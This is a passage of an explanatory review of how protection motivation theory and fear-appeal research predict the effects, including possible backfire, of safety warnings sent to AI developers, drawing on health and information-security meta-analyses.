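# Fear appeals and self-efficacy in safety messages to AI developers: what protection motivation theory predicts about backfire

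## What the theory says and what counts as backfire

The American psychologist Ronald Rogers published protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how fear appeals work. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to persuade people to take a recommended protective action. Broadly, the theory says that people act on a warning when they judge the threat to be serious and likely to reach them, and when they believe they can do something effective about it. Health researchers have applied the theory in hundreds of studies, and information security researchers use it to explain why employees follow or ignore security rules. Companies that develop leading AI models ("labs"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have reason to warn their staff about threats, and the theory is one way to predict when such warnings will fail or do harm. No published study appears to have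 tested it on the staff of a leading lab, so anyone who applies it there has to rely on findings from other groups, mostly students, members of the public and office workers.

Two imaginary messages show how widely fear appeals to AI developers can vary. In the first, a lab's security team tells engineers that foreign intelligence services are trying to steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who copies them to run it. The team asks every engineer to switch to a hardware login key by Friday and to keep weights off personal machines. In the second, the lab's leadership tells researchers that the systems they are building might escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and asks them to drop certain experiments, report worrying results early and accept delays to a launch. An engineer can do what the security team asks in an afternoon and can see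 how it would help. A researcher may believe the leadership's warning but still not know whether dropping an experiment would make a catastrophe less likely.

### From three components to six

In the 1975 version, motivation depended on three beliefs: how harmful the threat is, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response works. Rogers expected people to combine them by multiplication:

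motivation = severity × likelihood × effectiveness of the response

If any belief is zero, the product is zero. A researcher who is certain that catastrophe is coming, and also certain that nothing can prevent it, would therefore have no motivation to follow the advice.

Experiments did not support the multiplication, and Rogers dropped it when revising the theory in 1983, as Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues (2024) document with quotations from both versions in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*. In *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, Rogers (1985) described a hypothetical danger to 89 undergraduates and varied its harmfulness, its probability and the effectiveness of the response. Each of the three raised the students' intention to protect themselves, and the effects added up instead of multiplying. Rogers noted that people facing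 a real danger do not respond so rationally. This seriously limits what the experiment can show about backfire, because students considering a made-up danger have little to fear and so little reason to become defensive.

The 1983 revision also added self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the recommended action. The evidence for it came from an experiment with 153 undergraduate smokers. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) reports that they read invented educational essays, which varied in how probable and how serious they made the health consequences of smoking, how much quitting would reduce the risk, and how able the reader would be to control the habit. Higher probability, a more effective response and greater self-efficacy each strengthened the stated intention to stop smoking. The effect of self-efficacy also depended on how probable the harm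 seemed and how effective quitting seemed. The study's outcome was the smokers' stated intention to quit, not whether they did.

Self-efficacy can easily differ from response efficacy, the belief that the action would reduce the threat. A researcher might be sure that postponing a launch would help but know that only executives can postpone one.

The revised theory also includes the rewards of ignoring the threat and the costs of responding to it, for six components in total. The table applies them to the credentials message.

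| Component | What the person judges | Effect on intention | In the credentials message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Raises it | A hostile state obtains the model |
| Perceived vulnerability | How likely the threat is to affect them | Raises it | Attackers go after this engineer's account |
| Rewards of ignoring the threat | What they gain by carrying on as before | Lowers it | Quick logins, weights at hand on a laptop |
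| Response efficacy | Whether the action would reduce the threat | Raises it | A thief cannot log in with a password alone |
| Self-efficacy | Whether they are able to carry it out | Raises it | The engineer can set up the key |
| Response cost | Time, effort, money or career risk | Lowers it | An hour of setup and slower work afterwards |

Threat appraisal combines severity, vulnerability and rewards. Coping appraisal combines response efficacy, self-efficacy and response cost. Nearly all of these factors are harder to specify for the catastrophe message. The harm would fall on everyone, not on the reader in particular, the rewards of carrying on include a salary and absorbing work, and how much one person's restraint would help depends on what colleagues and rival labs do.

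Balla and Hagger (2024) review the health research in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*. In their account, information reaches a person from outside, through messages and other people, and from within, through personality and past experience. This information feeds the threat and coping appraisals, which produce protection motivation, in practice the intention to take the recommended action. That intention then leads to behaviour. Rogers put the threat appraisal first. Scott Boss and colleagues went further in an influential 2015 paper on security behaviour, where they proposed that people who see no threat, or who see more to gain from ignoring it, skip the coping appraisal altogether. On this view, an engineer who thinks no spy would bother with them would never consider whether hardware keys work.

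Researchers disagree about the role of fear itself. Boss and colleagues treated fear as a link between the threat appraisal and motivation and urged security researchers to measure it. Siponen and colleagues reply that Rogers explicitly rejected that role for fear and that the beliefs produce the motivation. On their reading, a lab doesn't have to frighten anyone, as long as staff come away with the right estimate of the danger. A sender controls the threat in a message but has much less control over what readers feel, and fear is only one possible effect. Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, cite a study of AIDS-prevention announcements in which only about two thirds of the fear appeals produced fear, while 97% of them changed at least two emotions.

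### Where a downward effect could come from

The additive form of the theory can be written as one equation:

M = a + b₁S + b₂V − b₃R + b₄E + b₅A − b₆C

M is protection motivation, S severity, V vulnerability, R the rewards of ignoring the threat, E response efficacy, A self-efficacy (the person's belief that they can carry out the recommended action) and C response cost. The constant a is a starting level, and the weights b₁ to b₆ are all positive. One more point of vulnerability therefore adds b₂ to motivation, even for a reader who thinks the recommended action is useless and so starts with lower motivation. In this equation, a stronger threat may raise motivation too little to matter, but it cannot reduce it.

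A single text can change several beliefs at once. Suppose the leadership's warning describes a future AI that would defeat any safeguard. Readers may finish it with a higher S and a much lower E. In the additive form, M falls if the loss in efficacy outweighs the gain in severity. But the drop in efficacy causes that fall, and the same threat would have raised motivation if efficacy had stayed the same.

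For threat itself to do harm, the theory needs something more. One candidate is an interaction, in which the effect of threat depends on the level of efficacy. The following numbers are invented. Let people rate threat and efficacy from 1 to 7, and let each extra point of threat change motivation by

−0.2 + 0.1 × efficacy

At an efficacy of 2, the two terms cancel and threat has no effect on motivation. More threat lowers motivation when efficacy is below 2 and raises it when efficacy is above 2. If a message raises perceived threat from 2 to 6, readers with an efficacy of 1 lose 0.4 points of motivation, while readers at 4 gain 0.8 and readers at 6 gain 1.6. If half the audience is at 1 and half is at 6, average motivation rises by 0.6 even though half the audience becomes less willing to act.

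Most interactions between threat and efficacy would not produce backfire. If the effect of each point of threat were 0.1 + 0.05 × efficacy, threat would work better on confident readers and still help a little with everyone else. In Rogers's original multiplicative model, low efficacy likewise shrinks the effect of threat towards zero but never makes it negative. So a study can find that efficacy strengthens the effect of a threat without supporting the idea that threats backfire. To support that idea, it has to show that the effect turns negative at a level of efficacy that real people report.

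In Rogers's 1983 version of the theory, the components add up within each appraisal and interact across the two. Siponen and colleagues make this point against the common view that the revised theory is purely additive. Empirical support for the interaction is thin. Balla and Hagger found that most health studies never tested for interactions, while several reported them and others tested but found none. According to Shen and Dillard, the meta-analyses up to 2014 showed no interaction between threat and efficacy.

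The other candidate is a separate defensive path, which also has a place in protection motivation theory. A defensive response is denial, avoidance or dismissal that reduces the fear but not the danger. The health literature usually calls it maladaptive coping. Balla and Hagger describe how a high threat can push people into distraction or denial, and people who respond this way are less inclined to protect themselves. To use invented numbers again, suppose each point of threat adds 0.3 to motivation directly and 0.5 to defensiveness, and each point of defensiveness takes 0.8 off motivation. The indirect loss is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the net effect is −0.1. If each point of defensiveness took off only 0.4, the net effect would be +0.1, and the message would help despite the denial it caused. Few studies have measured defensive responses and fewer have traced their effect on intention, so there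 are no reliable values to replace these invented ones, even for health behaviour.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte built the extended parallel process model around the defensive path to explain why fear appeals sometimes fail. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) borrows the psychologist Howard Leventhal's distinction between danger control, in which a frightened person deals with the threat, and fear control, in which they deal with the feeling. The model incorporates much of Rogers's theory and adds that fear itself drives people towards rejecting the message.

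*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how readers respond to a fear appeal. They first appraise the threat, and if it seems trivial or irrelevant, the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out, relying on their existing beliefs if the message doesn't address this. Their perceived efficacy determines which kind of response they have, and the perceived threat determines how strong it is. If they think they can avert the threat, they turn to danger control, and a greater threat makes them more determined. If they think they can't, they turn to fear control, and a greater threat makes them more defensive.

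The switch happens at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People with high efficacy never reach it, and people with low efficacy reach it at once. For those in between, acceptance of the message rises with the threat, then falls when the threat starts to look insurmountable. In the invented interaction above, by contrast, each reader's motivation moves in only one direction as threat increases. If Witte is right, a moderately confident researcher might respond well to a sober account of AI risk and badly to a more alarming one with the same advice. But this claim is about change within one person, and Shen and Dillard object that experiments on fear appeals have nearly always compared different people, which cannot show whether an individual has such a turning point.

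Two of Witte's cases come from environmental risk. The first is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US government announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but hardly anyone responded, because people assumed that their own homes were safer than average and underestimated the harm. High efficacy did not lead people to act when they perceived little threat. In the second case, European authorities reassured the public after the Chernobyl accident that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear plants, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public. Another 43% asked about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation. The authorities had talked about the size of the threat to people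 who mostly wanted to know what could be done. A lab that sends its researchers a long argument about the probability of catastrophe and one vague line of advice risks the same mismatch.

Witte and Allen's 2000 meta-analysis, also from outside AI, provides some evidence for the defensive half of the model. They found the most defensive responses where a strong fear appeal came with a low-efficacy message. This is compatible with the lack of an interaction that Shen and Dillard report, because people can become more defensive without becoming less willing to act, as in the version of the invented example with a net effect of +0.1.

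### Four outcomes that pass for backfire

Reactance is anger and resistance aroused when a person feels that a message or rule threatens their freedom to choose. Witte lists it with denial and avoidance as a way people control their fear, which seems too narrow. An engineer can be furious about a compulsory hardware key without being afraid, even if they agree that the key works and know how to use it. Neither Rogers's theory nor the extended parallel process model has a variable for the pressure the engineer feels, so neither gives reactance a separate causal path. Clearer instructions may therefore help a frightened reader without changing how a resentful reader responds.

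With reactance included, a disappointing message can have any of four outcomes, and people tend to call all of them backfire. The word is more useful if it refers only to outcomes worse than those of sending no message.

The mildest failure is that the warning has no effect. The engineer skims it, decides it is meant for someone else and carries on, like the householders who ignored radon. The lab loses only the effort it put into the message.

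A defensive response does not always count as backfire. After a warning, a researcher who had never considered changing how they work may start to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk but go on working as before. If a colleague who used to report worrying results now explains them away because the implications are too unpleasant, the message has backfired.

Reactance likewise counts as backfire only when the lab would have been better off sending no message. Some angry people complain but still comply. The message has backfired if people do the forbidden thing more often, or if they follow the letter of the rule but stop telling the security team about near misses.

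The remaining outcome is action the sender did not want. A researcher who fully believes the warning might resign, take it to a journalist, or move to a competitor that seems more careful. Such action is easily mislabelled. In discussing people who live beside a nuclear reactor, Witte classes angry protests as reactance, a way of managing fear. But a neighbour who campaigns to close the plant is trying to remove the danger, and may understand it better than those who stay at home.

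The additive equation can accommodate such behaviour if it is written separately for each action the person could take. Severity and vulnerability are the same for every action, while efficacy and response cost differ. A stronger threat therefore raises the motivation for every protective action by the same amount. It moves more people from doing nothing to doing whatever they already rank first, which may not be what the sender recommended. There are few alternatives to using a hardware key but many possible responses to catastrophic risk, and a researcher may well think that resigning publicly would achieve more than quietly abandoning an experiment. A lab's management might count the resignation as a loss while a regulator might think the warning had worked, so the sender needs to decide in advance which outcomes would be worse than sending no message.

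The accounts make the same prediction for readers who believe in both the threat and the remedy, but their predictions differ most for readers who believe in the threat and doubt the remedy. Many recipients of the catastrophe message could plausibly be in this second group.

| Account | High threat, high efficacy | High threat, low efficacy | Low threat, high efficacy | Low threat, low efficacy |
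|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive form of protection motivation theory | Strongest intention | Intention above that at low threat and low efficacy | Intention below that at high threat and high efficacy | Weakest intention |
| Interaction that changes sign (the invented example) | Strongest intention | Weakest intention: backfire | Moderate intention | Weak intention, but above that at high threat and low efficacy |
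| Extended parallel process model | Danger control: the person acts | Fear control: denial or avoidance | No response | No response |
| Reactance | Resistance if the person feels pressured | Resistance if the person feels pressured | Resistance if the person feels pressured | Resistance if the person feels pressured |

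## How well the theory predicts behaviour, and whether threats backfire

Researchers have tested protection motivation theory mainly through surveys and experiments. In surveys, they ask people how serious a threat seems, how well the remedy works and what they intend to do, then check whether the answers correlate. In experiments, they give people different messages and compare the results. Information security researchers rely heavily on surveys, while researchers in health and related fields have also published more than a hundred papers with experiments. Surveys cannot show that a warning did harm, so most of the evidence on backfire comes from health messages, tested mostly on students and other young adults.

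### What surveys of security behaviour show

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give the best overall picture. Mou, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature*, pooled 92 published studies and tested the theory's main relations together. Of the five beliefs, severity, response efficacy and self-efficacy predicted the intention to act securely. The evidence for perceived vulnerability was mixed, and there was none for response cost. The two efficacy beliefs had the largest average effects on security behaviour.

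In *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management*, Lowry, Moody and colleagues (2023) analysed a much larger collection of 383 studies from 341 articles. They pooled the correlations between beliefs, fear and motivation, then checked which of six competing models fitted them. Efficacy again predicted protection motivation better than threat did. Older research had largely neglected the rewards of ignoring the threat, but these also had a strong effect. People who saw more to gain from carrying on as before were less motivated to protect themselves and more inclined to respond defensively.

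A third meta-analysis started from the behaviour rather than from any one theory. In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019) reviewed 95 papers on whether employees comply with security policies, grouped the papers' 401 predictors into 17 categories and estimated the relative importance of each. They concluded that much of this literature has poor theoretical framing. A lab therefore can't assume that the six beliefs in Rogers's theory cover the main reasons staff ignore a policy.

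The most puzzling of the unsettled results concerns perceived vulnerability, which warnings usually try to raise. In *On the Impact of Perceived Vulnerability in the Adoption of Information Systems*, Hameed and Arachchilage (2019) reviewed 38 survey studies and tabulated 30 correlations between feeling vulnerable and adopting a security measure. Four were below 0.1, 13 between 0.1 and 0.3, and seven 0.5 or higher. They concluded that people who feel vulnerable are more likely to protect themselves, though they also cite studies that found the opposite.

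The spread may be this wide partly because cause runs in both directions. Feeling exposed may lead an engineer to set up a hardware key, but an engineer who already has one has good reason to feel safe. A survey that questions both engineers at a single point in time could find a positive correlation between feeling exposed and using a key, a negative one or none. Balla and Hagger recommend, among other remedies, that researchers use a conditional question, which here would mean asking engineers how likely an attack would be if they did not use the key.

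Response cost may also seem ineffective because the questions used to measure it are poor. Lowry and colleagues describe it as ineffective "as currently measured", so better questions might still show an effect. These results therefore don't justify telling a security team that engineers don't mind slower logins.

Lowry and colleagues side with Boss against Siponen on felt fear. In their models, fear mattered more than perceived threat, and the data supported separate paths for controlling danger and controlling fear. These findings come from pooled associations, so they do not show that a lab would do better by frightening its staff. People who already intend to act may report more fear because they have thought harder about the threat.

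Even the findings on efficacy vary between individual security studies. Wall and Buche (2017), in *To Fear or Not to Fear?*, found that response efficacy was among the strongest influences in some studies, had no detectable effect in another, and had a weak negative effect in a third. They also discuss a case in which self-efficacy made people less likely to take the recommended action, because confident people thought they could stay safe without the recommended tool. Engineers at an AI lab are probably more prone to this than most employees. Findings also conflict on how threat affects efficacy. Johnston and Warkentin (2010) found that people who saw a greater threat had less faith in the remedy and in their ability to use it, while other researchers found the reverse. If Johnston and Warkentin are right, an alarming message may weaken the beliefs it most depends on, even when it contains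 no discouraging advice.

No meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 seems to settle these points, and exceptions still appear in new surveys. In *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* (2026), the perceived severity of the threat from AI predicted students' protection motivation almost twice as strongly as self-efficacy did (standardised coefficients of 0.32 and 0.17). Response efficacy had no detectable effect. Few students would doubt that they could learn about AI, which was the action studied, so their confidence may have varied too little to predict much.

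### Why the theory predicts less at work

Mou and colleagues found that the relationships the theory predicts were generally weaker in workplaces than in personal use of computers. One plausible reason is that the harm at work falls largely on the employer. Another is that employees have reasons to comply that the theory leaves out, such as a direct order or the risk of a reprimand.

Low variation in intention can also explain why the relations are weaker at work. If a lab makes hardware keys compulsory, nearly everyone will say they intend to use one, so even a belief that strongly affects intention will correlate only weakly with it. The weaker relations therefore don't prove that employees' beliefs matter less, but they do make a survey of those beliefs a poorer guide to who will comply.

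The link between intention and behaviour showed the opposite pattern and was strongest in workplace and compliance settings. This makes sense for the credentials message, because once an engineer has agreed to set up a key, the deadline, reminders and help desk all make them more likely to do it. A researcher who decides to report worrying results early has none of this support, and may be under pressure to meet a launch date instead. Both messages reach people at work, but only the credentials message closely resembles the policies that security researchers have studied.

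### Why a correlation with self-efficacy is not enough

The health literature has the same pattern of correlations on a larger scale. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* (Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, 2000) pooled 65 studies with about 30,000 people and more than 20 health issues. Every component of the theory had an effect in the predicted direction, for both intentions and behaviour, and the average effect was moderate. Milne and colleagues published a second meta-analysis the same year. According to Balla and Hagger's summary of the two, severity and vulnerability had small correlations with intention and behaviour, and coping beliefs tended to have larger ones. Response cost had a medium negative correlation, unlike in the security research.

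Both meta-analyses looked at one pair of variables at a time, so neither could separate a belief's contribution from that of other beliefs that tend to accompany it. Balla and Hagger list further weaknesses in the studies. Most are correlational, most rely on self-reported behaviour, and many measure everything on one occasion. Few include past behaviour, which may account for much of what the beliefs appear to predict. Experiments often try to change several beliefs at once, which makes it impossible to tell which change caused the effect. Few studies test whether threat and efficacy interact, and Milne and colleagues lacked the data to include defensive responses.

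Past behaviour shows how misleading a correlation can be. An engineer who has used a hardware key for years is confident about using one and intends to continue. An engineer who has never touched one is less sure on both counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past use has a correlation of 0.6 with self-efficacy and 0.6 with intention, and that self-efficacy has no effect on intention whatsoever. Self-efficacy and intention will still have a correlation of

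0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

A correlation between confidence and intention in a survey would count as respectable support for the theory, even if training that made novices confident did not change what any of them intended to do. Intention can also produce confidence, since people who want to do something may persuade themselves that they can.

Even a real effect can shrink on its way to behaviour. Suppose that raising self-efficacy by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) raises intention by 0.4 standard deviations, and that raising intention by one standard deviation raises behaviour by 0.5. A message that lifts self-efficacy by half a standard deviation then changes behaviour by

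0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

standard deviations. A lab would need a very large trial to detect that.

Experiments that add efficacy information to a warning offer a more direct test. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) collected 158 comparisons with almost 20,000 participants, about 80% of them on health topics. It measured effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Fear appeals that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour, against 0.18 for those without such information. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.29 with this information and 0.31 without it.

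Self-efficacy may still matter. Only one experiment in the collection varied self-efficacy information on its own, and reassuring sentences may be a weak way to build confidence. An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, looked at interventions that had changed people's beliefs. The effect was 0.38 where only response efficacy had risen and 0.98 where self-efficacy had risen too. That result rests on 15 comparisons, and interventions that raise both beliefs may also be better in other ways. Still, a lab would be wise to help engineers set up the key, not just assure them that it is easy.

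### The dispute over backfire

Researchers in this dispute agree that fear appeals can work but disagree about what happens when people see a serious threat and have little faith in the remedy. Four meta-analyses bear on this, and their results range from a rise in defensive responses to a small benefit.

Witte and Allen found the most behaviour change when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message, as well as the defensive responses at low efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín criticise them for analysing the combinations of threat and efficacy with a standard analysis of variance rather than one designed for meta-analysis, and for classing a message as high-efficacy if it contained either kind of efficacy information.

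Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) thought that flawed methods had caused much of the confusion. Their review, *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and colleagues advise against threatening messages unless a pilot study shows that the intervention raises efficacy. The review found no effect of threat when efficacy was low, although later writers sometimes cite it as proof of backfire.

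*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a much broader review. It covered 248 samples with 27,372 people and averaged whatever measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour each study offered. The overall effect was 0.29, so the average person who received the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that fear appeals without efficacy statements do harm, from a weak one, that they only do less good. Their results fit the weak hypothesis, and they found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average.

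| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Threat where efficacy is low or the message leaves it out | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Weak and strong fear appeals, with low or high efficacy | Most defensive responses | More defensiveness, which need not mean less protection |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour | No effect on behaviour | Not found |
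| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples; attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | d = 0.21 without an efficacy statement | Not found |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons; intentions and behaviour | d = 0.18 without response-efficacy information | Not found |

Much of the disagreement comes from using "low efficacy" to mean either that a message doesn't mention efficacy or that its readers doubt the remedy. People can know what to do without being told, as most smokers know that quitting would help. The six small experiments that Peters and colleagues chose were designed to create a difference in efficacy itself. The researchers who receive the catastrophe message may already doubt the remedy, so those experiments are probably a better guide for them than the 154 samples in which the message didn't mention efficacy.

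Some experimenters have told people that the recommended action is difficult or unreliable. Bigsby and Albarracín expected such messages to do harm. The effect was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero, for messages that described the action as hard to carry out, and 0.23 for messages that cast doubt on whether it works. This is some of the best evidence against a general backfire effect, although it comes from only 10 and 17 comparisons, respectively.

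Comparing different studies can also hide a pattern that appears within individual studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues list results for several experiments that tested the same threat at low and high efficacy. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smokers' intentions to quit, the threat had no effect at low efficacy (d = −0.01, 277 people) and a large one at high efficacy (0.81, 278 people). Self and Rogers found effects of −0.55 and 0.64, with 42 people at each level. Smalec and Klingle, who tested messages urging people with bulimia to seek help, found −0.60 and 1.40, with 22 people at each level. These results look much as if the threat's effect is negative at low efficacy and positive at high efficacy. But the samples with the clearest negative results are too small to rule out chance, and in other experiments the threat had a larger effect at low efficacy. Wurtele and Maddux, who studied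 exercise, found an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message and 1.22 with both kinds.

Threats could also do harm in a minority of settings, even though the average effect is 0.29. The size of that minority depends on how much the true effect varies between settings. Tannenbaum and colleagues attributed about 85% of the variation between their results to real differences and the rest to chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them would then be negative. Bigsby and Albarracín attributed only 23% to real differences, in which case almost none would be negative. The two teams reached these different figures from overlapping sets of studies, so it remains unclear whether backfire is rare or fairly common.

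The comparison groups also make it hard to tell whether a warning is worse than silence. Tannenbaum and colleagues used a group that received no message where a study had one, and otherwise used a group that received a neutral or less frightening message. If a mild warning and a strong warning do equal harm, comparing them won't reveal the harm. *When information security depends on font size*, an experiment on security warnings, did include a group with no fear appeal. People who saw the least prominent and least threatening warning scored slightly below that group on every measure, including intention, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

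Most of this evidence does not cover defensive responses. Tannenbaum et al. and Bigsby and Albarracín counted only attitudes, intentions or behaviour towards the issue or action in the message. A researcher who follows the advice but stops discussing dangerous results with colleagues would count as a success. These larger meta-analyses did not test Witte and Allen's finding about defensiveness, so they do not refute it.

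The argument resumed in 2018, when Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues published a paper against what they called the false belief in fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on it, including one by White and Albarracín. The two large meta-analyses that found no backfire are not fully independent. Albarracín co-wrote both, and the later one, by Bigsby and Albarracín, reused 54% of the samples in the earlier one. Peters, Ruiter and Kok also wrote the 2013 meta-analysis and co-wrote the 2018 critique.

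Researchers have since begun to look for Witte's turning point within individuals. Bigsby and Albarracín cite studies from 2016 and 2017 that followed the same people through different levels of threat and found a curved relationship for fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues instead compared groups shown moderate or high levels of depicted fear. Across 21 samples, they found a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. So a lab whose message is already sober and moderately worrying has little reason to make it more frightening, even if doing so would not cause harm.

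### From intention to behaviour

Most studies measure what people say they will do, but a message can change those intentions without changing behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article, an experiment by Sato and Takasaki, measured vaccination itself, and it found that a fear appeal made no difference to how many people took a tetanus vaccine.

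Studies of road safety messages show that it is much easier to frighten drivers than to change their attitudes or behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a correlation of 0.64 between receiving a threatening message and feeling afraid, which is very large for this kind of research. Yet across the 27 driving samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11 and not clearly different from zero. If staff leave a lab's presentation visibly shaken, their fear is therefore little guide to what they will do later.

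Some evidence on behaviour is encouraging. Floyd and colleagues found the same pattern for behaviour as for intentions, and Peters and colleagues found clear effects in experiments chosen because they measured behaviour. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, had an effect of 0.43, about twice the 0.21 for repeated behaviour. The studies differ in other ways too, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from repetition. Among safety requests to AI developers, setting up a hardware key is a one-time task, while developers have to keep storing weights off personal machines and reporting worrying results early.

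### How far to trust each prediction

The ratings below concern the direction of each effect. All the evidence comes from people outside leading labs, and it can't be used to forecast how large an effect would be among AI researchers. Two rows depend on results not yet mentioned, from the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled. Messages that stressed only severity raised intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, while messages that stressed only vulnerability raised both. The vulnerability result strengthens the suspicion that the mixed security results are partly due to the weaknesses of surveys.

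| Prediction | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity raises intention | Surveys and experiments agree, but the effect is small and may not reach behaviour | Moderate |
| Perceived vulnerability raises intention | Positive in health experiments, mixed in security surveys | Moderate for health, low for security at work |
| Rewards of ignoring the threat lower intention | Strong in Lowry and colleagues' pooled studies; few older studies measured them | Moderate |
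| Response efficacy raises intention | Most surveys and experiments agree, in both health and security | High |
| Self-efficacy raises intention | Strong in surveys; statements about it add nothing detectable to a message | High as a correlation, low as an effect of reassuring words |
| Response cost lowers intention | Medium correlation in health, no support in security | Low to moderate |
| Threat achieves less when efficacy is low | Clear in six experiments, and compatible with Tannenbaum and colleagues; other meta-analyses found no interaction | Moderate |
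| Threat increases defensive responses when efficacy is low | Witte and Allen found this; few studies have measured it since | Moderate |
| Threat lowers intention when efficacy is low | No meta-analysis found it on average; a few small experiments point that way | Low, but not ruled out |

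## Finding out what AI researchers and engineers already believe

Whether a warning helps or harms depends partly on what its readers already believe. An engineer who doubts that hardware keys work needs evidence that they do, while one who trusts the keys but expects no attack needs evidence of the threat. No published study appears to have tested the theory at a leading lab, so nobody knows how common each belief is there. Public statements by lab staff in 2026 can't settle the question, because people who speak out may not think like colleagues who keep quiet. The closest evidence is about software developers, people who build machine-learning systems at ordinary companies, and AI researchers who mostly work at universities.

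### Software developers

Researchers have hardly tested the theory on ordinary programmers either. In a master's thesis, *Secure Coding Intention via Protection Motivation Theory Based Survey*, Sallinen (2020) found no earlier work that used the theory to promote secure coding. Sallinen sent a questionnaire based on the theory to 17 people, received nine replies and analysed the five from regular programmers at small firms. Three of the five said they were likely to use or study secure programming, and the other two were unsure. Sallinen concluded that the questionnaire had prompted this intention, but measured it only once, at the end, so the three may have had it already.

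The thesis also shows that a survey can easily miss the beliefs it is meant to measure. To measure self-efficacy, Sallinen asked whether people studied programming at work or in their spare time, and one measure of response efficacy was whether they had hobby projects. A keen hobbyist may still doubt that they can write secure code, or that secure code would stop an attacker.

A larger survey, *Developers' Privacy Education* (Alhazmi, Hameed and Arachchilage, 2022), asked 130 developers and designers about protecting users' data as European law requires. It used technology threat avoidance theory, a close relative of protection motivation theory that explains how computer users avoid threats such as phishing. Motivation correlated about as strongly with perceived threat (0.38) as with the perceived effectiveness of the safeguards (0.39) and self-efficacy (0.37), unlike in the large meta-analyses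 of security behaviour. With 130 people, though, each correlation could be off by about 0.15 in either direction, so the survey can't show which belief matters most.

Alhazmi and colleagues count response cost among the factors that lower motivation, but its correlation with motivation was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. In their open answers, however, participants complained that they had too little time to improve their secure coding. This may be another case of survey questions measuring response cost poorly. Motivation correlated at 0.54 with secure coding behaviour, but the developers reported both in the same questionnaire and nobody inspected their code.

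Researchers disagree about how threat and efficacy combine for developers. Alhazmi and colleagues report that threat is less strongly linked to motivation when efficacy is high, and that efficacy is less strongly linked to motivation when threat is high. In *Integrating PETs into Software Applications*, Boteju, Vatsalan and colleagues (2024) predict the opposite, that developers respond more strongly to a threat when they have an effective safeguard, but they have not yet tested this. They also argue that developers consider how severe a breach would be only once they accept that their own software is exposed. For example, the developer of a scientific calculator that stores no personal data has no reason to worry about identity theft, however severe.

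If Boteju and colleagues are right, a longer description of what a hostile state could do with model weights would not further motivate an engineer who has no access to them. This conflicts with the additive form of protection motivation theory, in which severity raises motivation at any level of vulnerability. A lab could test the two views by checking separately whether severity raises motivation among engineers who think attackers might target them and among those who don't.

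Other studies of developers cover more than beliefs about threats and remedies. *DASP* (2022) combines self-efficacy and response efficacy with a model of whether developers have the skills and opportunity to act. *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (2021) surveyed industrial developers using theories of policy compliance, awareness, stress from security demands and neutralisation (the excuses people make to themselves for breaking a rule). An engineer may believe the hardware key works and know how to use it, but find that an internal system won't accept it. A survey limited to the six components of protection motivation theory could miss that problem.

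### Security as someone else's job

People who build machine-learning systems face attacks that most programmers don't. An attacker can alter an input so that a model misclassifies it, corrupt the training data, or extract private information from the finished model. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with 15 practitioners at European start-ups, most of whom did not understand these attacks well enough to secure their systems.

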